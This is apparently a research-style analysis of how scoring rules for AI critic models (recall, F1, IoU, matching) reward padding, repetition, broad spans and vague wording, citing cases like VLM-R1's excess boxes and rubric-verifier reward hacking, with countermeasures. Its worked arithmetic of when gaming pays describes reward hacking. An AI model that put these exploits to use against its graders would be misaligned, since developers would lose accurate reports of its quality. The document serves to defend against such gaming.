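Other measures set other prices. Recall never falls when the critic adds a claim, so any claim with a chance of matching pays. Precision rises only if p is above the current precision. For the weighted F-score with weight β on recall, the threshold is the score divided by 1 + β². A critic with three claims, two matches and four reference errors would face these thresholds:

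| Reward | Current score | An extra claim pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted F-score, β = 2 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A repeated claim cannot match a new error, so its p is zero. The repeated claim lowers this critic's F1 from 0.57 to 0.50 but leaves its recall unchanged.

The F1 threshold is low for a critic that performs badly. Suppose two of the 20 steps in a solution are wrong and the critic cannot tell which. Naming two steps at random gives it an expected F1 of 0.10, while naming all 20 gives it 0.18. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that a completely uninformative classifier maximises F1 by labelling everything positive. F1 therefore does little to stop a weak critic from listing errors indiscriminately at the start of training.

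The formula applies once the critic has decided to report something, because the first claim also risks the reward for a correct empty list.

VeriPhy's results show how much the choice of measure matters. On 149 video clips with 304 reference flaws, VeriPhy reported 871 findings and matched 228 flaws. A simpler system, which breaks the prompt into closed questions about the video, reported 557 findings and matched 164. VeriPhy's recall is much higher (75.0% against 53.9%), but the F1 scores calculated from the published counts are nearly equal, at 0.388 and 0.381. Only 20% of VeriPhy's 314 additional findings produced additional matches, barely above the 19% at which F1 would have stayed the same. Xu and colleagues chose recall as the main measure but acknowledged that a system that flags everything would have perfect recall.

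*SPOTLIGHT* also measures the share of reference errors found, so extra claims don't lower the score there either. The vision-language model Qwen3 found 8.0% of the errors with a single request, and 13.3% when Chinchure and colleagues asked about each of six error types separately and combined the answers. The combined lists contained about 4,700 claims. If 13.3% of the 1,604 errors matched, only about one claim in 22 matched, and F1 was about 0.07. When F1 is that low, adding a claim with a 4% chance of matching would raise even F1 on average.

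### Excess boxes in object detection

The clearest evidence that models can learn to make extra claims when these are not penalized comes from training models to find objects in images. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw a box around each object on a list, though some listed objects were not in the image. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure that combines precision and recall for each object category and averages the results over categories.

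The model learned to draw far too many boxes, including repeated boxes with identical coordinates, because the standard scoring program skips any category that has no reference box in the image. A box for an absent object therefore did not lower the reward during training, and the model could raise its reward by reporting every object on the list. Output length grew sharply under a related reward, average precision at a single IoU threshold, particularly when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

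Shen and colleagues then multiplied mAP by a factor based on the number of boxes:

factor = min(1, reference boxes / predicted boxes)

If an image contains four objects, up to four boxes carry no penalty, a fifth reduces the factor to 0.8, and eight boxes halve the reward. These are the results on test images from COCO, a large object-detection dataset, and on OVDEval, a harder benchmark:

| 3B model | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
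|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Trained on mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Trained on mAP × factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training on mAP lowered the model's mAP on the test set, whose images together contain all 80 categories and where the scoring program skips none. The excess boxes did not increase recall either. Shen and colleagues warn that the factor may make a model too cautious and slightly reduce recall, but recall rose at all three model sizes they tested. It rose less than precision did, and by only one point for the largest model.

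The factor is more lenient than F1 because it applies no penalty until the number of claims exceeds the number of reference errors. A critic that has found two of four errors could add two guesses without reducing the factor, whereas each wrong guess would lower F1.

One-to-one assignment has also worked inside a training reward. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each predicted box with a reference box, then averaged the IoU of the pairs. Training with the boxes paired in sequence reduced average precision on COCO from 31.9 to 23.5, probably because correct boxes in an unexpected order lost their credit. For counting objects, the difference was only one point on the validation set (78.1 against 77.1). *VisionReasoner* (2025) also uses the Hungarian algorithm to compute its rewards for boxes and points.

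The average IoU in *Perception-R1* divides by the number of predicted boxes, so it behaves like precision, and a model can raise it by leaving out doubtful objects. In a smaller experiment, adding an F1-based reward for the number of objects increased average precision from 20.2 to 27.6. A separate penalty for missed objects raised it only to 28.1. These results support penalizing both excess and missing claims, although the task was to detect objects, not errors.

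### Rewards for lists of criticisms

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, saw similar behaviour in a text critic. Their critic compares two answers, lists its criticisms and chooses the better answer. During training, another model, gpt-5-mini, extracts the main arguments from the critic's text and from a human's critique of the same answers, and computes an F1 for how well they agree. The reward is:

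- −1 if the format is invalid
- 0 if the critic chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer, plus a bonus of λ (at most 1) if the F1 is above 0.5

Adding the bonus gave better results than rewarding the choice alone for both models tested, and the advantage was stable after about 70 training steps.

They first used recall to measure agreement, but the critic learned to produce too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. Before training, recall computed by Gemini 2.5 Pro over all the arguments had been the most accurate way to tell sound critiques from flawed ones, with 93.9% correct on 49 human-labeled critiques. The version they chose for training, F1 computed by gpt-5-mini over the main arguments, was 85.7% accurate.

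F1 delayed the problem but did not remove it. In longer runs, the critic repeated identical criticisms, its responses became very long, and it chose the right answer less often. Under strict one-to-one assignment, each repetition would have lowered F1, so the model computing F1 was evidently giving credit for repetitions. Wang and colleagues then instructed that model to check for repeated arguments first. This still depends on a language model noticing every repetition, including reworded ones.

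A program can enforce the limit more reliably. In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores every pair of reference and candidate criticisms as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and is told not to choose the matches itself. A separate program then computes the one-to-one assignment. A reworded repetition of a criticism may score 1 against the same reference, but the program can use that reference only once. *EnGRICH* uses this procedure to evaluate models, and a training reward could use it too.

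The cut-off at 0.5 creates another loophole, because a critic can add some unmatched arguments without losing any of the bonus. Suppose the human critique contains three main arguments. If the critic matches two and adds two unmatched ones, F1 is 4/7, or 0.57, so it still gets the full bonus. If it matches all three, it can add five unmatched arguments and still get the full bonus. Using F1 itself as the bonus would lower the bonus with each unmatched argument.

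### One error in two pieces, two errors in one claim

One-to-one assignment assumes that the critic and the annotators divide the errors in the same way. If the critic reports one reference error as two separate claims, only one can match and the other counts as a false alarm. If it combines two reference errors in one claim, one of the errors counts as missed. In both cases F1 is 2/3, even if the critic has understood everything that is wrong.

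Rules that allow such splits and merges treat them very differently. In the split below, the reference error occupies characters 41–60, and the critic marks 41–50 and 51–60 separately. In the merge, the reference errors are at 41–47 and 54–60, and the critic marks 41–60 as one passage.

| Rule | Split | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, any shared character | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One-to-one, partial credit | 0.50 | 0.41 |
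| Pooled characters | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two rules are among those that Belikova and Rykov compared. For a split, DetEval-1D applies its 80% coverage requirement to the claims together. It gives every claim and error in an accepted split or merge a credit of 0.8. Span Coverage F1 accepts any split whose pieces lie inside the error but rejects a merge that includes text between the errors. CLEval-1D deducts one character of credit for each extra piece.

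Forgiving splits brings back part of the problem with repeated claims. Suppose an output has two reference errors, and the critic marks one correctly and makes one false claim. Its Span Coverage F1 is 0.50. If the critic splits its correct claim into ten pieces, precision rises from 1/2 to 10/11 and the score rises to 0.65. Even DetEval-1D rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52. Joining the pieces into a single claim before scoring is safer, because splitting then has no effect on the score.

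A critic can also split an error because it reviews the output in parts. In one *SPOTLIGHT* experiment, Qwen3 examined each video in two-second sections, so a longer error could produce several claims. Chinchure and colleagues then had Qwen3 compare the written reasons and join claims that described the same error. They also removed duplicates from the reference list, because two annotators may record the same error separately. If two entries had a time IoU of at least 0.6 and a language model judged that they meant the same thing, they kept only the more detailed one. Without this step, a critic would have to report the error twice to get full recall.

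*VeriPhy* uses partial matches for a related case, in which an annotator records a flaw with several aspects and the critic identifies only one. Of the 228 flaws that VeriPhy found, 191 were whole matches and 37 were partial. Recall is 75.0% with full credit for partial matches and would be 68.9% with half credit. Full credit is reasonable if the aim is to direct a person to the problem, but if the score is used as a reward, describing the rest of the flaw doesn't increase it. If the critic reports the aspects as separate findings, only one of them can match.

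Another remedy, from research on grammar correction, is to search for the division of a system's changes that best fits the reference. In an example from *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), the reference contains three edits, and a system makes only one of them, changing "a doubt" to "doubt". An older scoring program divides this correction differently from the annotators and gives it an F1 of zero. The M² scorer tries different divisions and chooses the one that agrees best with the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.50. For a critic that writes free prose, a language model would have to make the division, which adds another source of mistakes.

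### Real errors that nobody recorded

All of these rules treat an unmatched claim as a false alarm, so a critic loses reward for reporting a real error that the annotators missed. Suppose an output has three errors and the reference lists two. A critique that reports only the two listed errors has an F1 of 1, while one that reports all three has an F1 of 0.80. If a GRPO group contains four critiques of each kind, the complete critiques get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, which trains the critic to leave out the third error.

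References for open-ended tasks can be very incomplete. In the translations that Popov and colleagues studied, only 44.3% of the third expert's marks matched a reference mark, so more than half would count as false alarms. The expert found 46.8% of all reference errors and 65.3% of the severe ones.

The annotators in the public WMT competition recorded far fewer errors than the experts. Their marks matched only 12.3% of the errors the experts listed, although 61.9% of their marks matched an expert's. One-to-one matching works the same way in both directions, so an expert scored against the WMT annotations would have a precision of about 12%. A critic trained on those annotations would learn to ignore much of what the experts consider wrong.

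New annotators in *SPOTLIGHT* matched only 26.8% of the reference errors on 80 videos. The reference errors were mostly sound, as human reviewers accepted 93% of the written reasons in a sample. Chinchure and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to the reference list combining several people's work, because one person is unlikely to write down a large number of errors.

Even experts overlook things. In *ArabiGEE* (Elhady, Kallas and colleagues, 2026), two designers of a scheme for explaining Arabic grammar errors independently applied it to 1,000 corrected words. They disagreed on 28% of the words, and about 60% of those disagreements came from oversights such as missed labels, so at least one designer overlooked something for about 17% of the words.

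When references are incomplete, the chance that a claim matches is the chance that the error is real multiplied by the chance that the annotators recorded it. Suppose the critic's F1 is 0.50, so an extra claim needs more than a 25% chance of matching to raise the expected score. If annotators record 80% of wrong numbers but only 15% of awkward phrases, the critic should report a number that it considers 35% likely to be wrong, since 0.35 × 0.80 is 0.28. It should not report an awkward phrase even if it is certain of the error, because the chance of a match is only 15%. Training on such data therefore teaches the critic which errors annotators tend to record, as well as how to find errors.

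A second round of annotation catches some of the errors the first one missed, but can roughly double the cost. *SPOTLIGHT* used two rounds and limited the second to annotators who had identified at least three errors per video. Showing annotators the earlier marks makes the work easier, but they may accept those marks too readily. To test for this, *MQM Re-Annotation* added false marks to randomly chosen words and labelled them as major errors.

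Another remedy is to check the unmatched claims and add the real errors to the reference. VeriPhy left 643 findings unmatched, a little over four per clip, and people could review that many once for a benchmark. But during training a critic makes new claims at every step, so a second model would have to do most of the checking, and the critic could learn to make claims that this model wrongly accepts. A reference built by planting errors lists every planted error, but it may still miss natural errors in the output.

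A developer can also reduce the penalty for unmatched claims by giving recall more weight. With β = 2 in the earlier example, a claim needs only an 11% chance of matching to be worth reporting, instead of 29%. The critic would then report more of the rarely recorded errors, but also make more false claims.

The most selective option is to exclude claims about parts nobody checked. For example, if annotators stopped at the first wrong step, the reference doesn't cover the later steps, so the scoring program can ignore claims about them. But the critic can then make any number of false claims about those steps without losing reward, much as the model in *VLM-R1* did with boxes for categories the scoring program skipped.

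## Broad and vague claims

A critic that has not found an error can still earn reward by marking a large span of text, such as a whole paragraph, or by making a claim vague enough to fit almost any error. The size of a broad claim can be measured, so it is simple to calculate when broad claims increase the reward. The credit for a vague claim depends on how strictly a judge reads it.

### Marking every candidate

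Suppose a critic has narrowed an error down to k passages of equal length, each equally likely to be the wrong one. If it marks one of them, it scores 1 when it is right and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/k under both F1 and IoU. If it marks all k, recall is 1 and precision is 1/k, which gives:

- F1 = 2 × (1/k) / (1/k + 1) = 2/(k + 1)
- IoU = 1/k

| Candidates | Mark one (F1 or IoU) | Mark all, F1 | Mark all, IoU |
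|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Hedging therefore raises a guessing critic's average F1 but never quite doubles it. A critic that knows which passage is wrong still scores much higher, at 1. Under IoU, a guessing critic averages 1/k however many of the k candidates it marks.

When the candidate passages have unequal probabilities, marking only the most likely one gives the highest expected IoU. Suppose the three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected IoU is 0.50 for marking the first, 0.40 for the first two and 0.33 for all three. The corresponding expected F1 scores are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.50, so marking two passages is best under F1.

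These results hold when a program scores each output separately and averages the scores. If a benchmark instead pools the characters of many outputs, hedging improves the score under IoU too. With five equally likely candidates per output, pooled IoU is 0.11 if the critic guesses one and 0.20 if it marks all five.

GRPO can also turn the indifference of IoU into a preference for hedging. Suppose six critiques in a group of eight mark the same one of five equally likely candidates, and the other two mark all five. The single guess is right on a fifth of such outputs:

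| | Single guess right (20%) | Single guess wrong (80%) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six critiques marking one passage | +0.58 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| Two critiques marking all five | −1.73 | +1.73 | +1.04 |

The broad claim gains 0.2 when the single guess is wrong and loses 0.8 when it is right. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two outcomes equally large, so the answer that scores higher more often gets the higher average advantage. Without that division, both averages would be zero. The effect disappears if the single guesses are spread evenly over the five passages, so it is strongest for a critic that has settled on one answer.

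### Marking the whole output

A critic with no idea where the error lies can mark everything. If the reference errors make up a share b of the text, recall is 1 and precision is b:

F1 = 2b/(1 + b)

This is 0.18 if 10% of the text is wrong, 0.33 at 20% and 0.67 at 50%. The IoU is simply b.

The formula is a special case of a result by Lipton and colleagues. If every character has the same probability b of being in an error and the critic marks a share s of them, its expected F1 is 2sb/(s + b), which rises until s reaches 1. Their rule of marking characters whose probability exceeds half the best F1 gives the same answer. That threshold is b/(1 + b) here, which is less than b, so every character qualifies.

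The same rule means that the level of suspicion needed for a mark can vary between outputs. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. A classifier that maximises F1 should label it positive if no other item in the batch looks more likely. If many other items each have a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the classifier should leave the item out. A critic trained on F1 could likewise mark a weak suspicion in one output and ignore a stronger one in another.

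Including error-free outputs makes marking everything a much worse strategy. If half of the outputs contain no error and 10% of the text is wrong in the rest, a critic that marks everything scores 0.09 on average, compared with 0.50 for one that marks nothing. The risk of a critic learning to mark everything is greatest when every training output contains an error or when the annotators marked long passages.

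### "Somewhere in steps 3 to 7"

The same arithmetic applies to steps. In the earlier eight-step example, the critic gives step 2 a probability of 0.30, steps 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.05 each, and steps 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18. Suppose one rule gives full credit whenever the claim includes the reference step, and two others compute F1 or IoU over the set of claimed steps:

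| Claim | Any claimed step | F1 over steps | IoU over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Steps 2, 5 and 6 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Steps 3 to 7 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Steps 1 to 8 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

If a claim counts as correct when any of its steps matches the reference error, a critic does best by claiming "steps 1 to 8". Under F1, it does better with a short list of the most suspicious steps than with a long range, and under IoU it does best by claiming only step 2.

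A single-index format rules out ranges only if the scoring program enforces it. A program that extracts the first number it finds would score "steps 3 to 7" as step 3, and one that accepts a match with any number would let a critic get credit by listing every step.

### Broad claims in practice

Some competitions publish the score for marking everything, which shows how much of a system's score requires no skill. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition on finding hallucinated passages, tested systems in 14 languages and drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams (Vázquez and colleagues, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) lists the organisers' three baselines: a trained classifier, a program that marks every character and one that marks none. The system in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) beat all three in every language except Chinese, where marking every character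 scored slightly higher.

Mu-SHROOM measured location by IoU, so a program that marks all the text gets an IoU on each output equal to the share of the text that the reference marks. Vázquez and colleagues report that the degree of hallucination varied across languages. An IoU that is impressive in one language could therefore be lower than this program's score in another.

*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* describes a competition on Arabic translations whose main score averages character F1 with an F1 for error categories. On the 138 development examples, marking each whole translation as a "sociolinguistic" error, the most common category, scored 0.3687. That beat the organisers' baseline model, which scored 0.2612, and came fairly close to GPT-5.5's marks, which scored 0.4236. Marking everything had an F1 of only 0.0474 when a match required identical boundaries.

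The Thakaa team also widened GPT-5.5's marks on purpose, because the score counts characters and a language model tends to mark only the word it considers wrong. If a small second model had marked an overlapping passage, the system extended GPT-5.5's mark to that passage's boundaries. As already noted, the gain was smaller under partial credit, and on the development examples alone it became a small loss:

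| Data | Gain under the competition's score | Gain under pooled partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,263 training and development examples (cross-validation) | +0.0090 | +0.0019 |
| 138 development examples | +0.0059 | −0.0014 |

In one example, GPT-5.5 had marked a four-character error exactly. Widening the marked span to include six correct characters lowered F1 from 1.0 to 0.571. Gains in cases where the annotators had marked more than the wrong word evidently outweighed such losses.

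On the final test, widening the marks improved the category score more than it improved character overlap. The category score rose from 0.4244 to 0.4396, while character F1 rose from 0.5137 to 0.5175. A wider mark probably matches a reference error more easily and so earns credit for its category. These gains are small, and the team published no margins of error for the final test.

Models mark long passages even when they have not been tuned to a scoring rule. Precision figures from Popov and colleagues imply that about 65% of the text in Claude Opus 4.6's matched marks lay inside the reference errors, compared with about 87% for the human expert. Counting any shared character as a match favours long passages and hides this difference.

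None of these systems was trained by reinforcement learning on the scoring rule. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* did test this, but its model explains decisions and does not criticise another model's output. The model must name which of ten features led an access policy to allow or block an action, and a program can compute the exact answer. One training reward checked only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision, and another measured only recall, so the model could satisfy either one by naming all ten features.

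| Training reward | Features named, start → end of training | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, two runs | 5.3 → 3.9 and 4.0 → 3.8 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency, two runs | 6.0 → 7.5 and 5.1 → 8.6 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 6.1 → 7.4 | 0.692 |

The true score, an F1 with small penalties, revealed the padding on these tasks but not on a set of real access policies. There, a model trained on sufficiency named nearly every feature and had the highest F1 of all the versions, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for two models trained on the exact score. About 70% of the features it named were relevant, and indiscriminate answers can get a high F1 when so much of the material is relevant. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, but the padded answers did not score lower.

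### Wording that fits any error

Here are three ways to describe the missing minus sign in the cosine example:

- "Step 2 drops a minus sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ."
- "The solution misuses a trigonometric identity."
- "The solution relies on a step that it does not justify."

All three are true. The last would also be true of almost any faulty solution, so a critic could write it without reading the mathematics. A model that checks whether this sentence is compatible with the reference error may well accept the match.

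Suppose a judging model accepts 95% of precise claims that are right and 5% of precise claims that are wrong. Let m be the chance that the critic's precise claim is right, and v the chance that the judge accepts a vague one. Being vague then pays if:

v > 0.95m + 0.05(1 − m)

For m = 0.10, vague claims become the better choice once the judge accepts 14% of them. This threshold rises to 32% for m = 0.30 and 86% for m = 0.90. The reward is therefore most likely to favor vague wording when the critic is weak or the outputs are hard, which is also when a developer most needs the reward to improve the critic.

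*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how a lenient judge can affect training. Models answered medical and scientific questions, and a language model acting as a verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria. The task differs from criticism, but the verifier makes a similar decision about whether a text contains a specified point.

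They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and counted a credit as wrong if three frontier models all rejected it:

| Verifier | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
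| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the frontier models' scores had levelled off. The model had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, by the end of training. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in the medical runs.

The verifiers wrongly gave credit 53,447 times, and a judge of critiques could make several of the same kinds of mistake. In 21.1% of these cases, the answer was only on the right topic, as in "misuses a trigonometric identity" when the error is a missing minus sign. In 17.9%, the verifier inferred a claim that the answer never stated. In the largest group, 32.9%, the answer met only one part of a criterion with several parts, much as a critique might name the right step but give the wrong reason. The proportions hardly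 changed during training and were similar for both verifiers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why such mistakes can grow. It studies training against a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Because the verifier rewards both equally, the wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. Other things being equal, training favours them more strongly as they become more common.

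What the model learns from correct answers can also make wrong ones more likely. For example, if accepted critiques tend to use more careful, qualified language than rejected ones, training encourages that language, and a vague critique may contain even more of it than a precise one.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot detect the problem from the training record, because the answers, rewards and model updates would look the same whether all accepted answers were right or some were wrong. The developer needs outside information, such as a person's judgement of a sample of accepted claims. In their experiments, a correction based on such checks reduced wrong acceptances and increased correct answers.

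### What the countermeasures cost

**Requiring a single index** prevents the critic from claiming a range and is very easy to check, but it has the limits already described for exact match and doesn't restrict how vague the explanation can be.

Requiring a critic to quote the text exactly ties each claim to a place in the text, and a program can confirm that the quoted words appear there. The rule needs a length limit, because a critic could otherwise quote a whole page, and a way to handle phrases that occur more than once.

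Omissions are harder to quote. In *JuICE*, one response lists some of Indonesia's minority religions but leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism. The annotation marks the incomplete list, but a critic could reasonably quote the sentence before it. Across the six best models, recall was 19% to 31% for missing cultural context, compared with 36% to 72% for explicit language mistakes. Disagreement about what to quote probably explains only part of the low recall, since recall was also low when models judged whole sentences.

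**IoU and containment** both remove the gain from a single broad claim, but containment can still reward a list of guesses. The table gives the expected scores for five equally likely, adjacent candidates:

| Rule | Mark one | Mark all five as one claim | Mark all five separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared character, one-to-one F1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Overlap F1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
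| IoU, set to 0 unless above 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment (Span Coverage F1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |

The 0.5 cut-off also removes the advantage GRPO gave to hedging, because a broad claim now scores the same as a miss. However, many claims that don't hedge also score zero. In the RAGTruth ultrasound example, marking only the two wrong numbers gives an IoU of 0.16. Containment avoids this, but it also accepts claims that mark a single character.

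**A cap on claims** can limit their number or the amount of text they mark. Limiting the number prevents long lists, much as the penalty for excess boxes did in VLM-R1, but one claim can still cover the whole output. Limiting the amount of text helps only partly. If 10% of an output is wrong, a critic that marks a random 20% of it has an expected F1 of about 0.13, compared with 0.18 for marking everything. A 20% cap would also limit a perfect critic to an F1 of 0.57 on an output that is half wrong.

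**Requiring an explanation** helps only if the judge enforces the requirement. In 16.6% of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the verifier accepted an answer that made the main claim but lacked a required reason or qualification.

**Requiring a correction** makes it harder for a critic to get credit for a vague claim. A critic that writes "cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ" is claiming a specific error, and a program can test the identity on a few angles. In translation or open-ended writing, many corrections may be acceptable, so a person or model would have to judge them. A critic might also solve the problem from scratch and present its own working as the correction, without having found the original error.

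A stronger judge reduces wrong credits but does not eliminate them. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B also wrongly rejected 3.2% of criteria on the medical questions, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

Instructing the same judge to be stricter is cheaper, but the judge will probably also reject some correct claims worded differently from the reference. Wrongly rejecting claims may do less harm than wrongly accepting them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, scoring rules that overrated answers did about 2.3 times as much damage as rules that underrated them, for the same amount of misranking. A second set of experiments gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

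Even a strong judge can enforce only the criteria in its instructions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while those who did not preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Instructions for judging critiques should therefore explicitly require claims to be specific enough to exclude other errors.

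A developer can test for vague claims with decoys, which are descriptions of other plausible errors in the same output. The critic earns credit only if the judge matches its claim to the reference error and to none of the decoys. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of matching a vague claim to any description and a 95% chance of judging a precise, correct claim correctly. If the comparisons are independent and there are three decoys, the vague claim would earn credit about 4% of the time (0.6 × 0.4³) and the precise one about 81% (0.95⁴). Each claim would need four comparisons instead of one, and someone would have to write decoys that are plausible but false.

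A developer can also test the judge before training begins. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used explanations written to have a known quality, including faithful, partial and padded ones, to measure how often each scoring rule gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. This happened in 21% of pairs with the sufficiency rule and 13% with the recall rule. In a similar test, the rate was 9% with a small Claude model as the judge. A model trained with that judge scored 0.865 in a single run, about the same as the average of 0.871 with the exact reward. For critiques, a developer could write precise, vague, broad and false versions of the same claims and check that the judge ranks the precise ones highest. They would have to repeat the test during training, because the critic may find wordings that the test didn't include.
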